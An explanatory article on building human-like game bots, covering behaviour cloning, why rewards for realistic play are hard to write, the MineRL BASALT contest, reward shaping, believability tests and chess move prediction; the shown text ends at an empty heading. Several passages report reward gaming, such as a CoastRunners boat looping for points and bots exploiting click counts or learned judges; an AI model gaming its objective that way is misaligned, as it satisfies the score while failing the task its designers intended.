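# Believable game bots without an explicit reward: imitation learning and its failure in unfamiliar states

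## What is a believable game bot, and how does one learn from recordings?

In video games, a bot is a program that controls a player's character, doing the moving, aiming and shooting that a person would otherwise do with a mouse or controller. Bots differ from most of the other computer-run figures, the shopkeepers and monsters that developers call non-player characters. According to *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020), a study based on interviews with seventeen professionals, designers fit a non-player character to a role in the story or to a feeling they want to produce, whereas a bot replaces a human player and should act as one would.

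A believable bot is one whose play observers or fellow players take for a human's. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) quotes one definition that requires behaviour indistinguishable from a human player's and another that requires only the feeling that a person is in control. Neither mentions winning, so a weak bot can be believable, while some of the strongest bots ever built would not pass for human. The definitions also don't specify which human the bot should resemble, though a child in the first week of play and a tournament professional play very differently.

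### What bots are for

Most players meet bots as opponents, in matches that are short of people or of people with the right skill. Bots also serve as teammates, replace players who leave mid-match, and playtest unfinished levels for studios. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) add that bots can be practice partners for beginners and company for experienced players whose friends are offline.

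In these jobs, playing like a person can be worth more than winning. A practice partner that never misses gives a beginner little idea of how people fight. People may struggle to cooperate with a teammate that makes good but unexpected moves. A playtesting bot that makes jumps no human could time will pass a level that human players cannot finish.

Playing too well can even make a bot less believable. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite two studies in which judges strongly associated pixel-perfect aim with bots. But without that precision, a bot is often too incompetent to pass for a person. The developers of PUBG: Battlegrounds, a "battle royale" shooter in which dozens of players land on one map and fight to be the last alive, faced this trade-off. They released an update to strengthen the game's weak bots, but the new bots reacted so quickly and aimed so accurately that players would have reported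 a human for the same play, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG's terrifying bots have been toned back down*. An emergency patch made the bots slower and less accurate.

The best evidence on how bots affect a game's players also comes from PUBG, whose developer added bots in 2020. The bots were weaker than most players and hard to tell from them during a match. In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Yang, Wang and Qiu (2026) followed 3,798 people from December 2019 to August 2020 and compared those who met bots with those who met only humans. According to George Mason University's summary of the work, *Fake it until they make it* (2026), players who met bots spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and played 16.7% more matches. They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends. University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* reports that last figure as a "28%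 increase in team play", but the number of matches with friends rose by only 8.8%.

The effects kept the same direction across the study's checks, but their size changed. *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* replaces the week-by-week adjustment with a count of US Covid cases, because the pandemic began in the middle of the study. The estimate for playing time is then about 33%. A model that treats weeks without play differently puts the rise in matches at 78%. The study was not a randomised experiment, so "substantially more" is a safer reading than "49.3% more".

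Yang, Wang and Qiu attribute the effect to confidence. A novice who eliminates a bot but cannot tell that it was one takes the win as a sign of skill and feels more useful to a team. Ten players they interviewed gave accounts consistent with this explanation; one said that bots were usually impossible to pick out, though match records reveal them afterwards. But the statistical analysis measures confidence indirectly, by the distance from which players eliminate opponents. The study also had no comparison group that faced equally weak but obviously artificial bots. It therefore supports adding weak, hard-to-spot opponents to a game like PUBG, but does not show how much of the benefit came from their being hard to spot.

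Nothing suggests that these bots learned by imitating players. In a letter to console players, which Birch reprinted in *PUBG Adds Bots to Matches on Console*, the studio described a largely hand-built design. Maps of walkable ground, called navigation meshes, kept the bots from stepping off cliffs. Their bullets followed the game's physics, and their accuracy varied with range. Analysts studied what real players carry at each phase of a match and set the bots' equipment targets accordingly. Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG Season 7 introduces bots on consoles* reported that machine learning was planned for later. The study covers the PC version, and its appendices attribute "learning capabilities" to the bots without describing any training on recordings. So a studio can make opponents somewhat believable with rules alone, at least when the opponents are supposed to lose.

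### The vocabulary, in one corridor

Suppose a shooter bot stands at one end of a corridor. An enemy is reloading behind a closed door at the far end.

The state is the full situation of the game at that moment, including where both characters stand, their health and ammunition, the door, and the enemy behind it. The observation is the part of the state that the bot can perceive, which here might include the corridor, the closed door, the bot's own ammunition and the click of a magazine. The enemy's position is part of the state but not the observation.

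An action is what the bot does next. In a simple version of the game, it might choose several times a second between walking forward, stepping left, stepping right, firing and waiting. The bot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. In modern work, the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each action, such as 0.6 for walking forward, 0.3 for waiting and 0.1 shared among the rest. The probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s is written π(a|s). Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses s for simplicity and notes that the observation can replace it when the bot sees only part of the state. The formulas below also use s in this way.

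A reward is a number, computed from play, that a learning bot is trained to maximize. In the corridor, it could be plus one for eliminating the enemy and minus one for dying. A demonstration is a recording of a player's observations and actions. If a person walks down the corridor, hears the click, hesitates, and steps to one side of the door, the recording contains what the person could perceive at each moment and the key presses and mouse movements that followed.

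### Scripts, reinforcement learning and imitation

The oldest way to make a bot is to write its behaviour by hand. A programmer decides that the bot fires if it sees an enemy, retreats if its health is low, and otherwise walks to the next point on its route. Studios organise such rules in structures like behaviour trees, which are branching hierarchies of conditions and actions. These scripts take little computation to run, and programmers know what is in them. Durst and colleagues describe them as still the most common approach in multiplayer shooters.

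Ten players in a three-dimensional map can stand in far more arrangements than anyone can write rules for, and a script reacts badly to the ones its author did not foresee. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a large boss monster that a team had moved to a map built for small creatures. The monster could not reach the players, so it stood there looking stupid until someone wrote extra rules to lure the players out. Two of the interviewees also found it harder to design a good bot for novices than for experienced players, even though novices are often the people who need one.

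Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with a reward. The bot plays over and over, and a training program adjusts the policy so that actions that tend to bring more reward become more likely. This method has produced superhuman players of Go and of the strategy game Dota 2. It needs a great deal of play, which some games supply slowly. An engineer in the same 2020 interviews recalled a game that supplied five samples a second to a bot that needed a couple of million. The method also needs the right reward. Plus one for a kill rewards the corridor bot for keeping its sights fixed on the door and firing the instant the enemy appears. This is effective but doesn't look human, and nobody knows how to define a reward for "moves like a person" to use instead.

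In imitation learning, the designer supplies demonstrations instead of a reward and trains the policy to act more like the recorded players. The policy picks up human habits without anyone having to list them. For example, the bot in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) sometimes shot at chickens, and it paused in the middle of a turn as a human player does when the mouse reaches the edge of the pad.

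Durst and colleagues directly tested imitation against scripts. They trained a movement controller on 123 hours of professional Counter-Strike, and human judges rated its play as more human-like than that of the game's own bots and of a rule-based bot written by experts. Its score was 16% to 59% higher on TrueSkill, which computes ratings from comparisons. Their argument against reinforcement learning concerns rewards, and they did not have the judges rate a reward-trained bot. Their own bot learned only where to move from the recordings, and hand-written rules controlled its aiming and firing.

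### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the player did from what the player observed.

While people play, software records the observation and the player's action at short intervals. At ten records a second, an hour of play yields 36,000 pairs. The developer then splits the recordings into separate pairs, shuffles them, and sets some aside for testing. Shuffling discards the order of events, which the training objective doesn't use because it treats each pair as an independent example.

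Next comes the training itself. For each recorded pair, the program looks up the probability that the policy gave to the action the human took, and computes a loss:

loss = −log π(a|s)

The logarithm is the natural one. If the policy gave the human's action a probability of 1, the loss is zero, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training searches for the network settings that make the average loss over all recorded pairs as small as possible. Take three moments from the corridor, in which the player walks forward, waits at the click, and steps left, and suppose that an untrained policy gave those actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1:

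(−log 0.8 − log 0.5 − log 0.1) / 3 = (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07

Most of the loss comes from the step to the left, to which the policy gave a low probability. The program calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would alter the average loss, slightly adjusts every setting in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on one small batch of pairs after another. For actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a turn, developers often use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions as the loss instead.

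This objective rewards matching people's habits, good or bad. Suppose 70% of recorded players go left at a fork and 30% go right, and nothing in the observation distinguishes the two groups. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. It cannot fall to zero because the players are unpredictable. Even if left wins more often, a bot that draws its actions from these probabilities will sometimes go right, as people do, while a bot trained purely to win would tend to settle on left. Santana, writing about robots and virtual characters that have a task to complete, counts hesitations and overshot turns among the flaws of human demonstrations, but a believable bot should copy them.

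After training, the developer measures the held-out loss, which is the same average computed on the pairs set aside at the start. A low value means that the policy predicts players' actions well in recordings it has not trained on. The policy then controls the character. It outputs action probabilities for the current observation, the game carries out an action drawn from them, and that action affects the next observation.

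This last stage is closed-loop play, meaning play in which the bot's own actions determine what it sees next. Robotics, where much imitation research takes place, has the same structure. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calls physical interaction a closed loop because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and its later observations. Behaviour cloning has no such loop during training. If the policy wrongly predicts a step to the right at the corridor door, the loss goes up, but the next example still comes from a human's recording. If the bot takes that step in a match, it has to carry on from wherever it ends up.

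A bot trained on recordings may end up somewhere that no recorded player went. A state that is absent from the training demonstrations, or very rare in them, is called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. The 2021 Counter-Strike bot often ran along ledges and jumped over obstacles much as people do, but it navigated poorly in one corner of the map that human players rarely visit.

A bot trained by behaviour cloning can predict players' actions well in held-out recordings and still fail in closed-loop play, when its own actions take it into unfamiliar states and one mistake leads to others. Its developers cannot simply correct this with a reward, because they chose imitation when they had no reward that described human play.

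## Why is it so hard to write a reward for realistic play?

A reward reduces a stretch of play to one number, and many different stretches get the same number. Suppose the corridor bot picks one of its five actions four times a second. In ten seconds it makes 40 choices, so there are 5^40, or about 9 × 10^27, possible sequences. A reward of one for a win and zero for a loss sorts them into two groups. Even if only one sequence in a billion wins, about 9 × 10^18 do, and almost none of those resemble human play.

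This problem is called underspecification. Many different policies satisfy the designer's score, and most of them do not look human. Training can do worse than pick one at random, because it searches for the highest score, and an inhuman policy often scores slightly higher than a human one. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, recall a bot trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to loop forever collecting power-ups for bonus points and never finished the race. They think it is a mistake to treat a reward as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation, and would instead treat it as one piece of evidence, possibly flawed, about what the designer wants.

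### Three rewards for one corridor

Say the designer wants a corridor bot that plays like an ordinary, competent person. The figures in this example are invented.

The designer first uses the win rate as the reward, giving one point for eliminating the enemy and zero otherwise. Training might produce a bot that constantly spins on the spot to see every approach several times a second, then stops with its sights on the enemy's head. Such a bot might win 95 rounds in 100. No person plays like this, but the reward doesn't penalize spinning.

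So the designer deducts half a point if the bot turns faster than a hand can move a mouse, and another half if its first shot comes less than 0.2 seconds after the enemy appears. The new bot turns at exactly the permitted speed and fires exactly 0.2 seconds after every appearance. People are less regular, since someone who has heard the magazine click will shoot sooner than someone who was looking elsewhere. The bot can score just as well by firing at the closed door from the first second of the round, because its first shot then comes before the enemy appears and there is no reaction time to penalise. The designer could also penalise shooting at closed doors, but people sometimes do that when they have good reason to think someone is behind one. The penalty should apply only when a person would have held fire, and the designer has no formula for that.

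The third attempt drops winning and rewards similarity to average player statistics. Suppose that players hit with 30% of their shots, jump six times a round and, averaged over everyone, stand on the centre line of the corridor. The reward could be

reward = −( |h − 0.30| + |j − 6| + |d| )

where h is the bot's share of hits, j its number of jumps and d its average distance to the right of the centre line, with positions to the left counting as negative. The best possible score is zero. A bot can reach it by jumping six times in a row against a wall, then standing in the middle of the corridor and missing seven shots in every ten, even at an enemy who stands still at arm's length. The averages leave out when and why players did these things. They can also describe nobody: if half the players hug the left wall and half the right, the average position is the centre line, where none of them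 stands.

More statistics would rule out more of these policies. The designer could compare whole distributions, and keep separate figures for near and distant enemies or for the moments before and after the click. A long enough list would contain the probability of every action in every situation, which is the human policy.

### Four Minecraft tasks and no score

A group of researchers, mostly from UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University, built a contest around tasks that are hard to score. The contest, MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. It was set in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and rebuild a world made of blocks. The organisers described each of the four tasks in a paragraph of English and supplied no reward.

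The easiest task was to find a natural cave, and in 2022 the bot had three minutes to do it. In the second, the bot had five minutes to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the bot's view when it ended the episode counted as the photograph. In the third, the bot had five minutes to build a pen beside a village house and lead at least two animals of the same kind into it. In the hardest, it had twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, without harming the village.

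Parts of this are easy to check. Minecraft keeps track of every block, so a few lines of code could detect that a bot had poured out its bucket of water. It is harder to write code that judges whether the waterfall is beautiful. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) write in *Navigates Like Me* that a reward for the house would need a definition of a house and a ranking of the features that make up the local style. A person understands all this immediately from the instruction.

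The organisers' clarifications have the same problem. They forbade digging down from the surface to find a cave, which ruled out one way to satisfy the wording without doing the task. They explained harm to a village with examples such as attacking villagers, damaging farms and taking animals from existing pens. A program can check only for the listed examples, so it would miss other kinds of harm that a human reader would recognise.

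Some of the difficulty came from the rules. Contestants could use nearly any method, including hand-written scripts, but they could not build a reward from hidden game information, such as whether the bot was standing in a village. The choice of game added to the difficulty. In many older Atari games, a bot that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so even bots driven by curiosity alone, with no reward from the game, tend to score well. Minecraft's design provides much less information about what a bot should do, because people play it with many different goals.

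Instead of a reward, contestants received demonstrations, sampled 20 times a second. For 2022, the organisers and OpenAI released more than 600 hours of demonstrations. In both years, the organisers also provided a baseline bot trained by behaviour cloning.

Human judges scored the bots by watching videos of two bots attempting the same task in the same world and choosing the one that had done it better, or declaring a draw. TrueSkill turned these judgments into ratings, which the organisers rescaled so that the average on each task was zero and no task dominated the total. The ratings are relative to the other entries, so scores from the two years can't be compared.

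The judging was noisy at first. In 2021, a small pool of contractors did the judging, and 80% of comparisons ended in a draw. In 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to justify each choice. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, though the organisers note that the change of judges may explain this.

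The lack of a reward also hurt the contestants. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their bot. The public leaderboard was little help because it had too few comparisons and its ranking turned out completely different from the final one.

### What the winning teams did

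About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams entered bots for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, trained a network to move by imitating the demonstrations, after masking out every action unrelated to movement. A second network sorted what was on the screen into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains and animals. A hand-designed program used these classes to switch between subtasks, and the team scripted whatever the networks did not learn. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the episode when the second network detected with high confidence that the bot was inside a cave.

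The other two prize-winners relied more on learning. Obsidian, in second place, used a method that infers a reward from demonstrations, with little task-specific engineering. NotYourRL, in third, trained a model to predict which of two clips was better. The model was right more than 80% of the time on every task, but using it as a reward did not visibly improve the bot, so the team left it out. The team had generated the training preferences with rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to a bot's, so this was a weak test of rewards learned from real human choices.

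The three teams finished so close together that a second round of judging might have reordered them. None made much progress on the house, and even the best bots found caves far less often than people did. Judges also compared how human the entries looked, and KAIROS won that prize too, so its mixture of imitation and scripts beat the other bots on both competence and human-likeness.

The second contest drew 63 teams, up from 37. Teams could build on VPT, a large network that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft, so their bots could walk and explore from the start. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

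The winner, GoUp, noticed that every task involved walking around, finding a target and then doing the job. It used a version of VPT to walk around. To find the targets, the team labelled thousands of images by hand and trained networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Much of the rest was scripted. To build a house, for example, the bot ran fixed sequences of key presses for the pillars, walls and door. UniTeam, in second place, searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to the bot's current situation and copied what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different or after 128 steps. Voggite, in third, improved the behaviour-cloning baseline and added a few handwritten rules, such as one that made the bot less likely to walk forward once it had started to build.

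The organisers recorded two experts doing the same tasks, and added a bot that acted at random. The judges' 3,049 usable comparisons gave these ratings:

| Task | Second expert | First expert | GoUp | UniTeam | Voggite | Behaviour-cloning baseline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
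| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp finished 1.05 points above the baseline and 1.44 below the weaker expert. Its lead over the other teams was largest on the waterfall and the house, where scripts could do the building.

The contest's scoring was underspecified too. The organisers wanted research on learning from human feedback, but judges saw only videos, so a house built by a script could score as well as one built by an agent that had learned to build. The organisers had expected something like this and set aside prizes for interesting research. One went to that year's KAIROS entry, which learned partly from human preferences and had an average score of −0.36, slightly below the baseline.

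### What became of the tasks

The organisers later turned the contest into a permanent benchmark. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes 13,928 demonstration videos and the judges' answers to more detailed questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. No learned bot did better than the experts on any of these questions. GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people, but did poorly on everything else about them, including their location and the quality of the photograph.

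The benchmark also includes simple measures of progress, such as the number of right-clicks, which roughly tracks how many blocks a player has placed. People make around 180 right-clicks when building a house. The organisers suggest watching such numbers during training but warn against using them as targets, because a bot could easily exploit them, for example by clicking at the sky 180 times without placing any blocks.

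The tasks remain only partly solved. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Mirror on them. One of its networks learned from videos of people playing and predicts what the screen should show next. The other learns which inputs will make that happen by trying things in the game. After five hours of this practice, Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts, compared with 95% for people, and made a waterfall in 36% (four of eleven test worlds), compared with 100% for people. No learned bot in the comparison succeeded at building an animal pen or a house.

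Ryu and colleagues used fixed criteria in place of human judges. A waterfall counted if the bot placed the water and finished with the waterfall in view, whether or not it was beautiful. Under these criteria, GoUp's scripts succeeded at building the house in 91% of attempts, close to the 100% for people. But the human judges of 2022 had scored its houses more than a point below those of either expert. A pass-or-fail test can reasonably track competence, but it hides much of the difference that the judges noticed.

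### The case for shaping the reward

Some researchers think a designer can make a bot much more realistic without fully defining human play. If a few obvious faults give a bot away, penalising those may be enough. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward to steer the bot's behaviour.

The best result comes from Milani and colleagues' *Navigates Like Me*, which studies how bots run from one point to another in a commercial action game. Two existing bots had learned from a reward for reaching the goal quickly. The researchers watched them play and saw that they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They trained a new bot with a penalty for each fault, such as 0.05 points for every collision, and gave it twelve turning angles to choose from instead of six. All three bots needed about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so observers could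 not use differences in skill to identify them.

Judges then watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of a bot, and picked the one that moved more like a human. The median judge was right 83% of the time with the old bots and 50% of the time with the new one, the same as guessing. This is strong evidence that a short list of penalties can work, at least on a narrow task. But all 92 judges of the new bot saw the same six pairs of clips. The researchers also changed the turning angles along with the reward, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

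Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, tackled two habits common among reward-trained bots in 3D games: shaking from side to side and spinning in circles. They counted a shake whenever the bot reversed its turning direction within a short window, and a spin whenever it turned through a full circle. The difficulty was how heavily to penalise these. Too large a penalty early on can stop a bot from learning the game at all, so they let the penalty grow with the bot's score:

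r′ = r − Λ·C, where Λ = W / (1 + e^(−(V − T)/h))

Here r is the game's reward, C the penalty for shaking and spinning, and Λ the penalty's weight. V is the bot's recent average score, and T is a threshold, with a suggested value of 80% of what an unpenalised bot achieves. W is the largest value Λ can take, and h controls how gradually Λ rises. While V is far below T, Λ is close to zero, so shaking barely affects the bot's total reward. When V reaches T, Λ is half of W.

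In a game about collecting bananas, this brought shaking and spinning down to roughly human levels, while the score stayed close to that of an unpenalised bot. A fixed penalty worked less well. It almost eliminated shaking, but by the end of training the bot was spinning about as much as an unpenalised one. The varying penalty also worked poorly in a maze with a hidden platform, where turning around is a good way to search. As the bot's score improved, the penalty grew and discouraged searching, and the score fell again. Ho and colleagues measured human-likeness with the same two counts they had penalised, so their results do not show whether the bots would look human to a person. Even the bot with the fixed penalty scored higher than the eight people they tested.

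A similar approach helped with simulated walking. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), which collects solutions to a contest, describes a walker that learned to stand still because the original reward barely penalised it. The developers increased that penalty and added one for keeping the knees straight, which produced a more natural walk. They avoided bonuses because, in trials, the walker had learned to collect the bonus in ways that made it walk worse.

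In all three cases, people looked at the behaviour first and then wrote penalties for its faults. This is sensible when the faults are few and easy to measure, the task has a clear goal, and someone will check the result for new faults. PUBG's bots had few, easily measured faults, since they reacted too fast and aimed too well. It is much harder to list everything that could be wrong with a house or with an hour of Counter-Strike. Producing varied play is also harder, because each style needs its own reward terms. In *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, Ingram, van Alten and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that used shaped rewards to produce three fighting styles in Street Fighter 5, but they doubt that designers can reliably capture behaviour this way.

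### Agreement with recordings as a stand-in

With imitation, the designer doesn't have to list faults. Behaviour cloning tries to estimate from recordings what people do in every situation, the complete table that the corridor designer could never write. But training improves agreement with the recorded actions, which is another stand-in for what the designer wants.

A bot can predict players' actions well on average and still fail at the task. According to Shah and colleagues' proposal for the BASALT contest, its first behaviour-cloning baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not usually make one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what players do. The 2022 recordings of this task last 84 seconds on average, or 1,680 actions at 20 a second. Suppose exactly one of those actions pours the water. A policy that has not learned when to pour could give pouring a probability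 of 1/1,680 at every moment, and its average loss would be only about 0.005 higher than that of a policy that knows the exact moment. At the fork in the road, the unpredictability of the players alone accounted for a loss of 0.61. A difference of 0.005 is easy to overlook in training, yet it determines whether the bot makes a waterfall. Voggite's developers dealt with this by giving rare actions more weight, which meant deciding for themselves that some moments in a recording matter more than others.

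## How can believability be measured without a reward?

The most direct way to measure a bot's believability is to have people judge it. This is slow and expensive, so developers also compare statistics of the bot's play with those of human play, or check how well its policy predicts human players' actions. A bot can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### Asking people

BotPrize, the best-known contest in believable play, ran for five consecutive years in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Bots and a roughly equal number of people fought in the same matches. Besides the usual weapons, players carried a judging gun they could use to tag an opponent as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the share of the judges' tags on that player that were "human".

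In 2012, two bots passed 50%, MirrorBot with 52.2% and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, with 51.9%. The other four entries scored between 16% and 36%. The human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

The judges could tell people from most of the bots, since they rated people as human 40% of the time and the four weaker bots only 25% on average. Gizmodo was therefore too harsh in concluding that they had utterly failed to recognise people, who should have scored 100%. But the judges were quick to call anyone a bot, so 50% is a poor pass mark. The 40% that people got is a better benchmark. By that standard, the winners were still distinguishable from people, because judges took them for human more often than they did actual humans.

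Mihai Polceanu argues in *MirrorBot* that his bot seemed more human because it mirrored other players' behaviour. UT^2 used recordings of people to explore the map and to free itself when it was stuck. With these recordings, it got stuck less often and for less time. Mirroring suits a contest in which judges walk up to players to inspect them, because a judge who jumps in front of a player may well take a jump in return as a sign of a person. It is less clear that mirroring makes a bot seem more human in a match where nobody is testing it.

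If judges must choose which of two players, a person and a bot, is the human, their readiness to call everyone a bot doesn't affect the result. Milani and colleagues used this format for their navigation bots. A bot is most believable when judges identify the human 50% of the time, as they would by guessing. If they do so only 30% of the time, they can tell the two apart but are mislabeling them.

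Milani and colleagues also asked judges to justify their choices, but people cannot always explain their own impressions. The judges became less accurate after the researchers corrected the bots' camera swings, collisions and coarse turns, and this is better evidence about which cues they had relied on. Some mixture of those flaws must have let them identify the old bots.

The verdict is based on only six short clips of the new bot, which show a little over a minute of its movement in total. The judges could also only watch, whereas a BotPrize judge could block a bot's path or shoot at it to see how it reacted.

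People have to judge a bot again whenever it changes. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) identifies this as the main drawback of human judging for machine learning, where a bot may go through a great many versions, and proposes a learned judge instead. This judge is a neural network that takes a record of movement and outputs the probability that a person produced it. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) also describes a simpler classifier, which de Cothi and colleagues trained to recognise the navigation patterns of artificial agents and then used to compare those agents with humans and rats. Both lines of work found that being good at reaching the goal was not enough to make a bot move like a human.

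A network trained to judge believability is easy to use, but it learns from particular bots. If all of those bots bump into walls, the network can do well by detecting bumps, and it may then pass a new bot that never bumps but spins in circles. Developers would need new human verdicts from time to time to check whether the network's verdicts still match people's. They would need them even more if they used the network's output as a reward, because a bot could learn to exploit it, as it could any other reward.

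### Comparing statistics of play

Statistics can show where a bot differs from people, which a judge's verdict often cannot. The developer has the bot play many matches, measures the same quantity in each, and compares the spread of values with that from human matches.

Position is the simplest case. Divide the corridor from the earlier examples into three equal stretches, and suppose that people spend 50% of their time in the near stretch, 30% in the middle and 20% at the far end. The bot spends 30%, 30% and 40%. To turn the bot's distribution into the human one, the developer would have to move 20% of its time from the far stretch to the near one, a distance of two stretches:

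0.20 × 2 = 0.40

The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement of probability that makes them match, where each amount moved is multiplied by how far it moves. It is zero when the distributions are identical. It accounts for distances on the map, so a bot that waits one step from where people usually wait scores better than one that waits at the opposite end.

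A distance of 0.40 needs a baseline, which the developer can get by splitting the human matches into two groups at random and measuring the distance between them. If the two groups differ by 0.35, the bot's 0.40 is unremarkable. If they differ by 0.02, the bot clearly favours different places than people do.

The same approach works for timings, such as the delay between an enemy's appearance and the first shot, and for how long players survive in a round. Averages can mislead, because bots that die after either 5 seconds or 75, in equal numbers, have the same average lifetime as people who nearly all die at around 40. Lifetimes also depend on the opponents, so bots and people should face the same ones. Otherwise, a bot that plays exactly like a person may die sooner than people did in the recordings because it faced better opponents.

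Measuring team tactics requires statistics about several players at once. Suppose two human teammates always split up at a fork, and either one is equally likely to take the left path. Two bots that each choose a path independently at random will also go left half the time, so their position statistics will match the human ones. But they will take the same path in about half the rounds, which the human teammates never do. The developer will miss this difference unless someone counts how often teammates separate.

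*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* notes that hand-made metrics, such as counts of circular movements, collisions and detours, fail to capture the finer details of human-likeness. Brief breakdowns also have little effect on such measures. If a bot stands frozen against a wall for half of one match in every hundred, it is frozen for 0.5% of its playing time, and its distribution of positions barely changes.

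### Predicting moves in chess

In a shooter, a bot and a person almost never face exactly the same situation, so their choices are hard to compare. Chess has no character to steer, but its moves are much easier to compare because both players see the whole board, the rules fix which moves are legal, and the website Lichess publishes its games. A developer can give a model a position from one of these games and check whether it predicts the move the person played.

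The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person chose. Nobody expects it to reach 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues point out in *Maia-2* (2024).

*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compared three models that learned from human games, Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1. All the test positions came from Lichess games played in September 2026, after every model's training data ended. One set had 30,000 random positions from rated games of every speed, a third of them from very fast "bullet" games. The other had 28,000 positions, split evenly among seven rating bands, from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. The blitz set left out time scrambles, the hurried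 play when a clock has nearly run out, because Maia-3 had not trained on them.

On the blitz set, the models were practically tied. Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each predicted 57.3%. By comparison, the chess engine Stockfish, limited to the player's rating, agrees with the person only 24% to 40% of the time. Marcus also averaged the probability that each model gave to the person's move, using a geometric mean, which is held-out loss in another form:

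average probability = e^(−loss)

Allie's 27.9% corresponds to a loss of 1.28, and Chessbook-1's 27.3% to a loss of 1.30. On the random set, Allie led in most rating bands, by as much as 2.8 points over Chessbook-1 among players rated 2200 to 2400.

Marcus then graded the models from 0 to 100 on five abilities:

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
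| Matching playing strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | None | 73 |
| Predicting who wins | 97 | 80 | 99 |

Allie 2.0 was the best at predicting moves but the worst at matching playing strength. According to Marcus, its playing strength drifts when it plays as a low-rated or high-rated player, while Maia-3 plays too well at low ratings. Someone who builds one of the entrants and also chooses the tests and grading scale can easily favour it, even unintentionally. Still, Chessbook-1 trails Allie on three of the five abilities, including time scrambles, which Marcus's summary presents as one of Chessbook-1's strengths.

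A model can predict well and still play at the wrong strength because accuracy counts every miss the same, whether the model's top choice was as sensible as the human's move or a blunder that loses the queen. In Marcus's example, a bot gives the right move a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over strange blunders. If people always played the right move, this bot would have a top-1 accuracy of 100% and a loss of only 0.05. But if it draws its moves from those probabilities, it will blunder about twice in a 40-move game.

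The first version of Allie provides independent evidence for this. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested several variants of it and an older rival in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One variant drew its moves directly from the learned policy. Another first looked ahead, trying more continuations in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. The two predicted human moves about equally well (55.7% and 55.9%), but the playing strength of the policy-only variant differed from its opponents' by an average of 127 Elo points, compared with only 49 for the variant that looked ahead.

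Elo points translate into results through a formula. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, counting draws as half,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating gap of 49 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 57%, and a gap of 127 gives it 68%. Against opponents rated around 2500, the version without search performed at 2136, which by the formula means an expected score of only 11%. The version with search performed at 2528. A difference of 0.2 points in prediction would not have revealed this difference in playing strength.

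### When the clock runs out

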